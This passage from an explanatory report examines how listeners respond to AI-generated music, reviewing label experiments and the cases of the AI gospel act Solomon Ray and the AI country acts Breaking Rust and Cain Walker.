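The second study dealt with that problem by labeling four human pieces and four by AIVA, a program that composes music, as either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI". The AI label led to fewer and less engaging stories, regardless of who or what had composed the piece. Wu and Holmes (2026) conclude that the meaning people find in music depends partly on what they believe about its creator. The listeners seem to have assumed that an AI composer had less to communicate.

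This could matter a great deal in gospel and country, where the singer's own story is part of the appeal. An AI label might do less damage to a country ballad than to a piano piece, because the lyrics tell a story even to listeners who know that nobody lived it. It might also do more damage, if listeners feel that the story is now a lie. Experiments with instrumental music can't show which effect is more likely.

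### Labels across fifteen styles

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) tested a much wider range of music. It used 76 instrumental tracks made with Suno and another generator, Stable Audio, in 15 styles of electronic music, jazz, pop, rock and soul or funk. Each of 178 participants rated 18 tracks. Although all the tracks were AI-generated, only one group read that AI had composed them. A second group read that they came from movie soundtracks, and a third read that some were human and some AI, and had to tell them apart.

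On a scale of 1 to 5, the tracks averaged 3.18 when presented as soundtracks and 2.88 when presented as AI music. The third group's ratings averaged 2.87. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.3 overall, and by about the same amount in every genre. Of these studies, this one comes closest to contradicting the idea that people accept AI in some genres but not in others. But the tracks included no country or gospel, and the participants weren't fans of the styles they heard.

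The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual listeners and tracks, the gap shrank to 0.21, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 0.43. The "movie soundtrack" label may also raise people's expectations, in which case part of the gap is a bonus for soundtracks rather than a penalty for AI. The generator mattered more than the label, since Suno's tracks scored about 0.6 higher than Stable Audio's.

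People's general attitude to AI was the best predictor of how much they liked the music, with a correlation of 0.37, so it accounted for about 14% of the differences between listeners. In the group that had to guess, tracks that sounded more human were also better liked, with a correlation of 0.78. Dubstep, a kind of electronic dance music, sounded least human, and soul was among the styles that sounded most human. Soul is the closest of the 15 styles to gospel, so AI gospel may benefit from sounding human, though that wouldn't mean its audience tolerates AI.

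### When people would pay, replay or share

Charts count purchases and plays, so experiments that measure these are more useful here than those that measure feelings. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-made pop and electronic dance songs. On average, listeners said they were more likely to replay the AI songs. Learning that AI had made a song made them less keen to hear it again and lowered the amount they would pay for it, mainly among pop listeners. A separate experiment with only electronic dance music found no such drop, with or without vocals.

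Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe also found that listeners' ratings of AI music can differ from their actions. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) reports that 88% of people preferred human-made music in principle, but within 60 seconds they rated the same AI song just as highly whether it was labeled AI or human. They were still 15–25% less willing to replay AI music, explore the artist or share it. Poe thinks people like AI songs but "don't want to be seen liking" them.

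If Poe is right, an AI song should do better when people can choose it privately. Buying a download is private, but recommending a song to a friend or requesting it from a radio station is not. This would fit the fact that AI acts do well on sales charts and badly on country radio, although the low cost of reaching a sales chart and the caution of radio programmers also explain that pattern.

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, asked 152 people to choose between one Suno track and one human track in each of two moods, calm and upbeat. Some saw correct labels, some saw swapped labels, and some had to guess. These are the shares who preferred the AI track:

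| What listeners saw | Calm | Upbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 41% | 37% |
| Swapped labels, with the AI track marked as human | 72% | 50% |
| No labels | 69% | 39% |

In the calm pair, the AI track lost when it was labeled correctly and clearly won when it was labeled falsely. Most people also preferred it without any label. Of the 34 who did so, 32 thought a human had made it, but so did about three-quarters of the whole unlabeled group. People may also decide that a track is human-made because they like it. There was only one pair of tracks for each mood, so the difference between calm and upbeat could come from those particular tracks. Ray Chaudhuri also works for Myndstream, the company that supplied the human music.

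### Why the results differ

| Study | Music | What the researchers measured | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chia and colleagues | Pop songs | Feelings, wish to replay or buy | More positive feelings, otherwise no clear change |
| Wu and Holmes | Instrumentals, partly classical | Imagined stories | Fewer and less engaging |
| Stammer and colleagues | Instrumentals in 15 styles | Liking, strength of emotion | Lower than for "soundtracks" |
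| Friedrichsen and colleagues | Pop and electronic dance songs | Wish to replay, willingness to pay | Lower, mainly for pop listeners |
| Edelblum and Poe | AI-generated songs | Ratings, willingness to endorse | Equal ratings, less endorsement |
| Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri | Calm and upbeat instrumentals | Choice between two tracks | AI track chosen less often |

Genre probably explains some of the disagreement. Stammer and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Shank and colleagues in which an AI label didn't change ratings of electronic music but lowered ratings of classical pieces. They also cite Déguernel and colleagues, who found a bias against AI among Irish folk musicians. Together with the results for dance music, this suggests that people mind AI less where they expect machines and more where they value tradition. Tradition matters in gospel and country, so the experiments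 are weak evidence for the opposite of the claim about YouTube. But genre can't explain all of the disagreement, because the two studies of pop songs had conflicting results.

The participants differed too. Chia's students were 20 years old on average, and most were pop fans. A 60-year-old churchgoer or a young American who has read angry posts about AI might react differently to the same label. In DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025), the researcher Philippe Pasquier, who has found no bias for or against AI music, said the reaction depends on whether AI composed, performed or merely polished the piece. Listeners who see only an "AI" label have to guess which.

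The studies' results may depend most on what the researchers measured. A listener can feel happy during a song, imagine no story, rate it 4 out of 5 and still refuse to pay for it. Given those answers, Chia's study would find no problem with AI, but Friedrichsen's would. Willingness to pay is the best of these measures for sales charts, although naming a price is easier than paying it.

People may also adjust their answers if they guess what an experiment is about. Someone who hears four songs credited to names like TuneSoft and four credited to names like Victoria Moore can easily guess that the study is about bias, and may try to look fair. Chia's team started with 90 students and excluded those who guessed the purpose or weren't paying attention, leaving 64. Excluding them was reasonable, but the students who guessed may also have been those with the strongest views on AI. Stammer and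 colleagues gave each person only one label, which makes the purpose harder to guess.

### Not noticing, not minding and preferring

Three people might buy the same AI gospel song. One believes the singer is real. Another knows AI is singing and likes the song just as much. The third likes it more because AI made it. Each adds one sale to the chart, but only the second and third accept AI.

When buyers learn that AI made a song, those who hadn't noticed may stop listening, those who don't mind will continue, and those who prefer AI may look for more. In MAX's survey, respondents' most common reaction to learning that AI had made a song they liked was to feel deceived and disappointed that it had no human artist. More than a third of Gen Z said they would stop liking the song, compared with 15% of Gen X and baby boomers. An AI song with mostly older fans might therefore keep a larger share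 of them after they find out, whatever its genre.

There is good evidence that many people don't notice when a song is AI-generated. In the Friedrichsen and Lecamwasam experiments, AI songs also did well with listeners who didn't know how they were made. These listeners preferred the sound of particular recordings, not AI music as such, and that preference can disappear once the songs are accurately labeled.

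Many people also say they don't mind AI-generated music. About a third of Luminate's respondents are neither more nor less interested in music because AI made it, and Edelblum and Poe's listeners gave equal ratings whichever label the music had. In the Deezer–Ipsos survey, 40% of music streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening, according to Wendel, but they may not always do so because they won't always recognize it.

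A real preference for AI seems less common, though not negligible. In Luminate's latest figures, 11% of people were much more interested in music because AI had made it, and another 17% were slightly more interested. Some of this interest may be curiosity, and downloads bought out of curiosity still count on sales charts. In Wendel's survey, 66% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once to find out what it was like.

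The average effect of an AI label can hide differences among listeners. Suppose a label puts off 80 of every 100 country fans, makes no difference to 15 and attracts 5. The average effect would be clearly negative, but the 5% who were attracted would be far more than enough to fill a country sales chart. To explain the chart places, researchers need to know how many people are in each group.

### An experiment with gospel, country and pop fans

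A proper test would recruit fans of all three genres from a representative panel and record their age, race, religion and general attitude to AI. It would use many unfamiliar songs in each genre, some AI-generated and some human-made, so that one unusually good song couldn't decide the result. The AI songs should come from a current generator and have vocals, since most published label experiments used instrumentals.

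One group would see only "human" labels and another only "AI" labels, and the researchers would present the study as a general survey of new music. A third group would see no labels and say at the end who they thought was singing, which would measure how many fans of each genre fail to notice that a singer is AI. Everyone would rate the songs and get a few dollars to keep or spend on downloads, since buying a download is close to the behavior that a sales chart counts.

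The researchers would then calculate the label effect for each genre and subtract one from another:

difference between genres = label effect in gospel − label effect in pop

If the AI label lowered pop ratings by 0.3 points and gospel ratings by 0.1, the difference would be +0.2, meaning gospel fans were more accepting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need roughly 780 people for each combination of genre and label, assuming individual ratings typically vary by about one point and each person rates one song. Three genres and two labels would require about 4,700 people, plus the group without labels. Having each person rate several songs would reduce that number, but none of the published label experiments is close to that size.

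Some fans should also hear songs from the other genres. If gospel fans tolerate AI in both gospel and pop, the tolerance comes from who they are, perhaps their age or their general view of technology. If they tolerate it only in gospel, the tolerance must come from something about the music or its religious purpose. The AI label could also have one version stating that a woman wrote the lyrics about her own life and another stating that AI wrote the lyrics too. Comparing responses to the two would show whether a human lyricist is enough to make an artificial singer acceptable.

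## Christian and gospel music: Solomon Ray and the argument over worship

The story of Solomon Ray, an AI persona, is close to an accidental experiment on whether gospel fans mind an AI singer, which nobody has surveyed them about. In the autumn of 2025, many Christians came to love Solomon Ray's songs, and then a well-known singer told them the songs were AI-generated.

### How Christopher Townsend made a soul singer

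Christopher Jermaine Townsend of Mississippi, the man behind Solomon Ray, is a conservative activist and former Air Force analyst who raps as Topher. He performed at a rally that coincided with the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and Spotify later removed his song "The Patriot", according to Christianity Today's *The Current No. 1 Christian Artist Has No Soul* (2025). Solomon Ray has a gentler image, that of a Black man in a fedora who sings about rest and temptation.

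Townsend described his method to Billboard in an interview that Baptist News Global's *Do you hear what I hear* quotes. He tells ChatGPT that he wants a gospel song with a choir, gives it lyrics and an idea for the hook, and keeps changing the result until the words flow. Then he pastes the text into Suno and regenerates each section until he likes it. The online service Landr mixes and masters the recording, and another, Artlist, generates pictures of the singer. ChatGPT also suggested names after Townsend asked for some that were "biblically sound" and suited a Southern gentleman.

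Townsend made the four songs of *A Soulful Christmas*, finished the artwork and uploaded the release to DistroKid between one evening and the next night. Christianity Today says AI wrote the lyrics, while Townsend calls the process co-writing. Nobody can tell how many of the words are his without seeing his drafts.

### How listeners found out

"Find Your Rest" came out on 20 October 2025, and many of its first listeners found it on TikTok. An album, *Faithful Soul*, followed on 14 November, and within days Solomon Ray topped Apple's Christian charts.

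Townsend hadn't hidden the use of AI. The act's Facebook page read "AI Voice/Mississippi Soul", and at least one Instagram video had a small, clickable "AI info" note. But the Spotify biography described a "Mississippi-made soul singer", which most people would take to mean a human. Whether listeners knew the voice was AI probably depended on where they found the songs.

A human musician also named Solomon Ray leads worship at a church in Kalispell, Montana. Friends texted to congratulate him on his new music. Some were joking, but others, who may have seen only the name on a chart, thought the music was his. Ray told Christianity Today that he recognized the AI at once from the high end of the vocals, but that most listeners wouldn't.

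On 19 November Forrest Frank, one of the best-known artists in contemporary Christian music, posted a video about Solomon Ray. "At minimum, AI does not have the Holy Spirit inside of it," he said, and he found it weird to open your spirit to something that has no spirit. Peacock reports in *AI Music Tops Christian iTunes Charts, Popular CCM Artists Respond* that Frank also said he already avoided secular music and certainly wouldn't listen to AI. Many of his followers were astonished. One asked whether Solomon Ray really wasn't a person, and another had just discovered that Juno Skye wasn't one either.

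Townsend answered the same day, calling himself "the man behind the machine". He said that the music was an extension of his own creativity and that a Christian had inspired it, even if a Christian didn't perform it. He accused Frank of gatekeeping.

Frank did have something to lose, since he had just released a Christmas single and Solomon Ray was ahead of him on the charts. But Christianity Today had already quoted a critic making the same objection in 2022, when an AI gospel singer was still a curiosity with no hits. The critic said that Christian music invites people to join a journey of faith, and that the invitation means more from someone already on it.

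### What happened to the audience

The available figures show that Solomon Ray's audience grew by about half after the news that the act was AI-generated, and was no smaller two months after Christmas. The act had 324,000 monthly listeners on Spotify on 21 November. A student writing on a Seton Hall University blog, apparently in the Christmas season, gave a figure of nearly 500,000, and a report that RealClearReligion's *Here AI Am to Worship?* (2026) excerpted in late February gave 499,000. Roll to Disbelieve, a blog by a former Christian, says instead that most Christians turned on Solomon Ray once they knew, but it gives no figures.

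Streaming figures suggest the same. In December, Axios reported the act's claim of more than 7 million streams across all platforms. Luminate counted 18 million in the United States alone by 26 February. If both numbers are roughly right, about 60% of the 18 million came at least a month after the argument began.

Spotify's monthly figure counts anyone who has played a song in the past 28 days, so it can rise even if many of the original listeners left. If half of the first 324,000 had stopped listening in disgust, 337,000 newcomers would still have brought the total to 499,000. Publicity certainly brought some newcomers, and Spotify's automatic recommendations may have brought others who never heard about the AI.

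In *Listening to AI Worship Music Makes Me Jealous*, Saint-Ulysse (2026) argues that God created people with limits for a reason, and admits to playing Solomon Ray's songs on and off for several weeks despite knowing they were AI-generated. A viewer of the "Silent Night" video called the lyrics beautiful but said they felt wrong "coming from a thing without a soul". Edelblum and Poe's experiment found a similar split between enjoying an AI song and endorsing it.

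A few prominent cases like this one can't show how common any of these reactions is. Reporters wrote about Solomon Ray because the songs were hits, and they mostly quoted musicians, pastors and people with strong feelings. Listeners who heard the news, didn't mind and kept listening had no reason to contact a journalist. The case does show that an AI gospel act can stay successful after people learn it is AI, but not every act does. Xania Monet's weekly streams fell by more than half in six months.

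The excerpt in RealClearReligion names other Christian acts that show signs of being AI, such as frequent releases, no concerts and no way to contact the singer. These signs aren't proof, since a private musician who records at home would show most of them too. The audiences were modest, with 68,000 monthly listeners for Glory in the Ruins, 59,000 for The River Sons and more than 39,000 for Jaxon Maverick Phoenix.

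Townsend has kept the project going. In November 2026, Solomon Ray's "Seated" won best music video at the first AI Music Awards, and its creator told other makers in the acceptance speech not to neglect their visuals (Lawrence, 2026, *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards*). Other AI musicians chose the winners, so the award doesn't show what churchgoers think.

Lawrence also cites figures from SIQA, the company behind the awards. Gospel made up 8.7% of the AI songs submitted to SIQA's charts in the first quarter of 2026 but 21.2% of the chart positions, about two and a half times its share of submissions. If SIQA counts positions week by week, however, a couple of long-running hits could account for much of the difference.

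### A Black gospel voice from a text prompt

Solomon Ray appears as a Black man and sings in a Black Southern style, but many of the songs' buyers were probably white. Rick Pidcock notes in the Baptist News Global article that white evangelicals make up a large part of the audience for Christian music. He says many people were encouraged to see a Black man welcomed there so enthusiastically, before they learned that Solomon Ray was AI-generated.

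Mia Moody-Ramirez, a journalism professor at Baylor University who is writing a book on digital blackface, told Axios that AI music is another way to appropriate Black people and make money from them. Axios defines digital blackface as people who aren't Black exploiting Black people online, often through stereotypes, so the term doesn't fit Townsend, who is Black.

The complaint about making a product out of Black people doesn't depend on Townsend's race, though. He created his Southern gentleman with prompts, and a white person in another country could use the same ones. Moody-Ramirez's criticism therefore applies more strongly to music generators than to Townsend.

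Townsend told Axios that gospel is open to anyone who treats it with reverence and sincerity, and that he wants to enrich it. That defense would also protect the white maker, which is what critics fear. He could have argued more narrowly that he is a Black Mississippian working in the music of his own region, but he doesn't rely on that in the statements Axios quotes.

According to an essay in Musicology Now, gospel styles have circulated in both Black and white churches since the late nineteenth century, and white evangelicals have long adapted them and used them politically. The essay raises the concern that AI reduces these styles to something anyone can transfer, without the social purposes that once went with them.

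Another concern is the singers whose recordings were used to train the generator. The pastor Josh Olds points out in Baptist News Global that record companies have sued Suno, alleging that it copied songs from YouTube. If those songs included recordings by Black gospel singers, the singers may have earned nothing from Solomon Ray's success. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell Tech, raised a nearly opposite concern with Axios, that training data may leave out marginalized groups. Both problems could exist for different kinds of music, and only the AI companies have the information to determine whether they do.

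Some of the anger is about Townsend's politics. Pidcock objects that the streaming income goes to Townsend and serves his larger aims. Townsend told Axios that Solomon Ray is "a musical project, not a political puppet", and told Billboard that some people would judge the songs by what they think of him. Conservatives have criticized the act too. In The Blaze's *AI Christian songs are topping charts* (2026), the host Rick Burgess says that the Spirit is supposed to inspire worship, and that AI has no spirit.

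### Telisha Jones and her poems

Telisha Jones, the creator of Xania Monet, can give a better answer to people who say nobody is behind an AI song. Jones owns a printing company in Olive Branch, Mississippi, and wrote poetry as a hobby, according to Songfacts' *Xania Monet*. She began putting her poems into Suno to teach herself to use AI, and tried different prompts until it produced a powerful female R&B voice.

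"The lyrics are 100% me," she told the CBS presenter Gayle King in November 2025, according to BET's *Gayle King Clocks AI Artist Creator's Tea*. She said the poems came from her own life. According to the CBS Mornings (2025) summary of the interview, she also wanted people to know there was "real emotion and soul" in the words. TechRound had credited her with most of the words, not all, but either way her share looks larger than Townsend's.

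King asked whether Jones, who can't sing, had taken a shortcut past people who had spent years practicing. Jones replied that she still put in the work and regarded AI as an instrument. Her answer addresses effort better than singing, because when Monet's voice cracks on a line about heartbreak, the listener hears a program's imitation of grief, even if the line is true.

The R&B singer Kehlani complained that Jones had won a multimillion-dollar deal while "doing none of the work". That objection is about labor and money, and would apply equally to a secular song. People began to ask whether a machine should sing about God's grace only when Monet released "Let Go, Let God". Jones answered that AI can carry the message to more people, and cited Monet's popularity as proof.

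As with Solomon Ray, some of Monet's early fans didn't know she was AI-generated, so her earliest plays are poor evidence that people accepted an AI singer. Songfacts says that Jones wasn't open about the AI at first, and that record executives became suspicious when Monet declined to sing for them or appear on a video call. Songfacts dates Jones's disclosure to the CBS interview, but the press had been writing about an AI artist since the record deal in September.

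Solomon Ray seems to have held on to listeners better than Monet, at least in the first months, even though a human wrote Monet's lyrics. The two acts differed in too many other ways, including genre and the size of the initial publicity, for this to prove anything, but it doesn't support the idea that human-written lyrics keep listeners loyal.

People who make AI songs care a lot about having a person behind the song. Many nominees at the AI Music Awards said they had stories to tell but lacked the skills to set them to music (Richwine and Ross, 2026, *New awards show celebrates AI music and its creators*). Monet won song, album and artist of the year at the awards.

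### "The message is still the message"

Defenders of AI gospel often say that a song's message about God matters more than who or what sings it. "Who am I to say what God will or won't use," Townsend asked in his reply to Frank, and he called himself an instrument. They reason that if God can reach people by any means, Christians should not rule any out.

Gordoni's *AI Tops Christian Artist Charts on iTunes* quotes a statement from Solomon Ray's Instagram account defending the use of AI. The statement calls AI "a new tool God allowed us to have" and says that "the message is still the message" and that souls who need it don't stop to check the method. If the fruit is good and people feel closer to God, it asks, why tear it down? The image of fruit comes from the Gospels, where Jesus tells his followers to recognize false prophets by what they produce.

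Christianity Today calls this a utilitarian view of Christian music, which treats a song chiefly as a way to spread the gospel. The view has a long history in the Christian music business. The historian Leah Payne describes contemporary Christian music as a mix of business, devotion and religious instruction, and its makers took up radio and television for the same reason that Townsend took up Suno. Anyone who accepts their use of radio and television needs a reason to object to AI.

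The weakness in this argument is that it's hard to tell whether the fruit is good. Townsend told Axios that he had received thousands of messages from people who felt "seen, comforted, and spiritually lifted". Only he has read them, and it isn't clear from them how many of the senders knew that the singer was AI. Jones's appeal to popularity is weaker still, since plenty of songs that no Christian would defend are popular.

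The argument also implies that if only the message matters, a creator who hides the use of AI does as much good as one who discloses it, and perhaps more. Some who make the argument may not want to accept that. Townsend labeled his accounts, so he apparently believes that something besides the message matters.

### Scripture set to music by AI

The message-first argument is strongest when the words come from the Bible. In December 2024 Micah Fiechter's father, a pastor preparing a sermon on a passage from 1 John, asked his son to turn the passage into a song. The congregation would hear the words sung while reading them on a screen. Fiechter, now 28, later founded Music Bible, an app that launched in September 2026 with more than 30,000 songs, all using the biblical text unchanged.

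The Citizen's *AI Turns the Bible into 30,000 Songs* (2026) reports that 72 paid staff in 11 countries work on the songs, combining AI with human review. A staff of that size could feasibly review them all. If the songs average three minutes, playing each once would take 1,500 hours, or about 21 hours per employee.

Listeners can choose among 11 styles in English, including country, jazz and workout music, and three in Spanish. Fiechter said the hip-hop version seemed to intrigue users most, according to Christian Today's *Nashville team uses AI to convert whole Bible into musical form*. He wants people to memorize scripture as easily as pop lyrics, and to remember the Bible rather than the app. Michael Blanton, who worked with the Christian stars Amy Grant and Michael W. Smith, has joined as executive producer, and the company plans to bring in human musicians.

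Fiechter told The Citizen that he wanted to offer the word of God without interpretation. But setting a text to music involves some interpretation, even if the words don't change. A composer who sets "The Lord is my shepherd" as a quiet lullaby reads the psalm differently from one who gives it a dance beat, and the same is true when a program chooses the style.

Smaller projects take a similar approach. Sebastian Timosson, a teacher and worship leader from Stockholm, memorized Bible verses at breakfast with his mother as a child. In *The Living Word Collective*, he describes how he now uses AI, among other tools, to set scripture to music word for word so that people can learn it by heart. Some listeners have told him that the songs helped with verses they had never managed to retain.

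Baptist News Global quotes a homeschooling mother who had already set dozens of passages to music for her children. She is torn about AI and rarely uses it, but says it has been a gift for recording songs she would otherwise have no time to produce. David Shepherd writes in *Music-making* (Evangelicals Now, 2026) that he records his own words and melodies as unaccompanied voice notes and has AI turn them into finished pieces. Under a strict definition, his songs may be AI-assisted rather than AI-generated, since the tune is his. He discloses his use of AI on his website.

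Most of these people make songs for family, friends or Bible students, and they aren't trying to reach the charts. Their example makes it hard to claim that Christians in general reject AI music. Nobody can tell how many others are doing the same, because songs made for use at home never reach a streaming service.

In *AI Scripture Songs?*, Derek, a church music director who writes Worship Strategies, describes hearing watery-sounding artifacts in a musical Bible plan from the Bible app YouVersion. He suspected AI, though he stresses that he has no confirmation. He grants that God's word has its effect however people hear it, but the true words didn't feel true to him in that voice. He wouldn't stop anyone from listening, but he will always promote the human-made alternative.

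### Who has to have lived the song

In the churches where gospel grew up, testimony means standing before other people and telling them what God has done for you. "If you've never been born, how can you be born again?" the Rev. Chris Hope, who runs a church consulting firm in Boston, asked Axios. Hope regards AI artists as an extension of the synthesizers that churches already use and doesn't object to their existence, but he does object to people forgetting that they aren't human. A Christian influencer whom Gordoni quotes says the song doesn't have the same effect when nobody struggled, turned to God and found peace.

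The Solomon Ray of Montana cares more about effort. "God wants costly worship," he told Christianity Today, and he said that someone who has AI generate a song has put none of their heart into it. Kelsey Kramer McGinnis, the magazine's worship correspondent, stresses what people gain by making music together, which a man working alone overnight misses.

These objections don't all apply to the same songs:

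| Song | Whose words | Who sings | What a critic could still object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon Ray's songs | Townsend and ChatGPT | AI | Uncertain testimony, a voice without a spirit, little effort |
| Xania Monet, "Let Go, Let God" | Jones, by her account | AI | The singer hasn't lived the words |
| A psalm on Music Bible | The Bible | AI | The voice, and who shaped the music |
| An AI-written hymn in church | AI | The congregation | The words come from nobody's life |
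| "It Is Well with My Soul" in church | Horatio Spafford | The congregation | None of these |

Spafford wrote his hymn after four of his daughters drowned. Most people who sing it have suffered nothing comparable, and nobody thinks they are insincere. So a hymn can express its writer's testimony even when someone else sings it. Jones could say the same of her own testimony when it is sung in Monet's voice. Hope might answer that, unlike a program, a churchgoer has griefs of her own to bring to Spafford's words.

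The newsletter writer Jacob Hayward challenges Frank's argument about the Holy Spirit by asking whether all worship music by human writers has the Spirit in it. If it doesn't, human authorship doesn't guarantee the Spirit's presence, and perhaps Christians should treat AI songs as they treat secular ones. One of Frank's commenters asked whether it would matter if a Spirit-filled Christian chose the words. Frank could reply that a person may have the Spirit and a program can't, but the argument would then be about the person using the program, as Townsend wants.

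Worship songs are hard to judge by effort. Townsend paid for credits and regenerated section after section, while a professional can write a worship chorus in an afternoon. If worship requires hours of work, some AI songs would qualify and some human ones wouldn't. Ray's point may be that the work should change the person who does it, which a critic can't measure from outside.

Olds directs the criticism at the churches. He argues that AI could imitate Christian music so easily because the industry already relied on simple chords, predictable emotions and stock phrases. This explains how the songs could pass for human work. It explains less convincingly why people loved these particular songs, since the same formulas produce thousands of others that nobody plays. In *Can we worship God using artificial intelligence?*, Rashid (2026) also thinks modern worship was already disembodied and that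 AI makes this worse. Rashid has never listened to Solomon Ray and doesn't plan to.

### Listening alone and singing in church

People don't need anyone's permission to listen in private. One reviewer of Music Bible on Apple's App Store had used it 13 days in a row as part of a morning routine, and another recommended it for people who don't like reading the Bible. Neither reviewer mentioned AI. Someone who plays a psalm while making coffee may care only that it is pleasant and accurate.

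A worship leader usually decides what a congregation sings. Jon Huff, worship pastor at a Baptist church in Cartersville, Georgia, found AI songs among his congregation's suggestions and wasn't sure whether people knew the songs were AI-generated. He told them he would avoid such songs, according to Religion Unplugged's *As AI Music Climbs The Charts, Church Leaders Urge Caution And Discernment*. His members evidently liked the songs enough to want to sing them, so, as with country radio, the absence of AI songs from a service may reflect one person's caution more than the congregation's taste.

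Singing together also removes the AI voice, the feature that bothers critics most. A congregation that sings a Solomon Ray song uses only its tune and words. Kevin Uhrich, a worship pastor in Gainesville, Florida, accepts AI in production but insists that a human write the words. By that rule, a congregation could sing Jones's lyrics or a psalm from Music Bible, but probably not a song that Townsend wrote with ChatGPT.

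In The Christian Post's *Natalie Grant warns Church on use of AI to shape spirituality* (2026), the singer Natalie Grant draws the line elsewhere. She calls AI a beautiful tool but a dangerous one when a couple of prompts can produce something that shapes a person's experience of Jesus. That concern applies at least as much to someone listening alone as to a congregation, which has a pastor to vet the words. She also expects AI to make people want live performance more.

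Kenny Lamm, who advises Baptist churches in North Carolina on worship, is more open to AI songs than the two pastors. He says that AI can't replace the heart and witness of human worshippers, but he would judge its songs by the same standards of theology and musical quality as any others. He asks what a church should do if an AI song meets every standard and expresses the congregation's faith wonderfully.

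## Country music: Breaking Rust and the argument over authenticity

Breaking Rust, an AI cowboy, led the country sales chart in November 2025 with "Walk My Walk," which had about 2,500 downloads. Nobody has publicly defended the act, whereas Solomon Ray's creator defended that act on the day Forrest Frank criticized it. Breaking Rust's songs credit a writer by name, but reporters who looked for the writer found almost nothing. Country fans like to know whose life a song is based on, so the missing author became a large part of the story.

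### The cowboy and the missing songwriter

Breaking Rust released "Walk My Walk" and "Livin' on Borrowed Time" in October 2025 on the EP *Resilient*. The songs soon held the top two places on Spotify's Viral 50 list for the United States, according to Holler, a country music site. An Instagram account that appeared on 15 October paired clips of the music with videos of a cowboy leading a tragic life in a bleak future. By early November the account had more than 27,000 followers, Taste of Country reported, and Breaking Rust had eight songs on Spotify.

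Taste of Country also reviewed "Walk My Walk". The reviewer found the voice compelling, with a gravel like Chris Stapleton's but deeper and less dynamic, and heard very little else in the recording. The narrator, a man with mud on his jeans, has survived hell but never says what it was. Anyone who doesn't like how he talks can "kick rocks". The reviewer compared the lyrics to quotes from inspirational posters, strung together with folksy phrases, and called the music "soulless", despite being more open than most people to AI songwriting. In *Is Breaking Rust and the song 'Walk My Walk' an AI creation?*, Combs (2025) noticed horses and whiskey in the act's other songs.

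Combs reports that streaming services list Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor as performer, composer and producer. Taste of Country searched for Taylor in the catalogs of BMI and ASCAP, which collect royalties for songwriters, and found no one by that name. The name may be false, or the writer may not have registered. The name also appears on songs by Defbeatsai, an earlier AI act that specialized in X-rated country.

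Aaron Ryan of Whiskey Riff also followed the trail that far before he "hit a dead end", he said in an interview carried by Utah Public Radio (UPR, 2025). Ryan thought the people behind such songs stayed hidden because AI was controversial in country music. Moderelli observes that most AI acts are just as obscure, and that Xania Monet, whose creator gives interviews, is an exception.

Landrum (2025), in the Associated Press article *AI country hit “Walk My Walk” built on Blanco Brown’s sound*, reports that one of Defbeatsai's Instagram pages promoted Echo, an obscure music generator, with an invitation to "make your own hit country song". Echo's listed developer is Abraham Abushmais, who co-wrote a couple of songs on a 2019 album by the country singer Blanco Brown. Abushmais didn't respond to the AP's request for comment.

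Nobody has explained how Breaking Rust's recordings were made. Saving Country Music's *AI Song Tops Billboard Chart* attributes them to "AI programs like Suno" but gives no evidence. Another candidate is Echo, Abushmais's app. If he was involved, he had an obvious reason to use it, and a No. 1 would have been good advertising for it. According to Wieduwilt, the commentator Palamara heard a "weird digital shimmer" in every track, especially in the vocals. That suggests a generator but doesn't identify which one. It's also unclear whether a person wrote any of the lyrics.

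### Blanco Brown and the borrowed voice

Brown, a Black singer and producer whose 2019 hit "The Git Up" mixed country with rap, learned about "Walk My Walk" when many friends messaged him about it. One said that somebody had typed Brown's name into an AI and made "a white version" of him. Brown described Breaking Rust to the AP as "a white AI man with a Black voice". He has never had consistent support from country radio, and he saw the song's success as another case of other people in Nashville getting the credit for what Black artists invent.

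Landrum treats it as fact that the song's phrasing and melodic shape came from Brown. Whiskey Riff is a little more careful, saying that Brown's argument "has some legs" because of Abushmais. The connection suggests that someone close to Defbeatsai knew Brown's music well, but it doesn't show that anyone used his name in a prompt or trained a model on his recordings. Taste of Country's reviewer heard Stapleton in the same voice. The prompts, which only the maker has, would probably settle the question.

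Brown recorded his own version in a studio, then prepared a second with new lyrics and a new arrangement. "If someone is going to sing like me, it should be me," he told the AP. In *Blanco Brown on AI, Authenticity, and "Walk My Walk"*, Nickels presents the recording as a way of putting humanity and faith into a song that began with AI. Brown said he wasn't against AI or angry with Abushmais, since real people also borrowed from him every day without crediting him.

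His cover complicates the complaint that no one lived what the song describes. Listeners who like "Walk My Walk" can now hear it from a man who has struggled in country music, though the lyrics are just as vague.

### Two names for Cain Walker's maker

Cain Walker, the other AI act high on the country sales chart that month, has a smoother, more mainstream sound. Walker's Apple Music biography credits both Walker and Breaking Rust to Taylor. But Justin Langer, an Australian cricket coach and newspaper columnist, writes in *AI-generated country singer ‘Cain Walker’ too good to be true* that Dallas Little made the songs with Suno. Little is the South Carolina man behind Eddie Dalton, the AI soul and blues singer.

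The two may have worked together, one name may be an alias, or one of these sources may be wrong. Little told Showbiz411 (2026) that he writes all his songs and labels every social media video as AI. Langer found no such disclosure on Walker's Instagram or Spotify pages. This is only weak evidence against a link to Little, because someone can label videos without labeling a profile page.

The answer affects how much the November chart shows about country. Even if Little made Walker, only two people were behind that week's AI hits, and one of them later had the same kind of success in soul.

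### Songs that are easy to copy

Kristin Robinson of Billboard told Science Friday that country's formulas make it easier to generate a realistic song, and some songwriters agree. In VICE's *This Genre Considers Authenticity a Core Value*, Kassie Jordan of the duo Blue Honey says that "the lyrics aren't as deep as they used to be" and that much of popular country has become shallow and easy to duplicate.

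This fits how generators work. They build songs out of likely continuations, so they should do best in a style where human writers usually choose the likely continuation too. "Walk My Walk" is good evidence for the theory, since it is made of stock phrases and a great many people took it for ordinary country.

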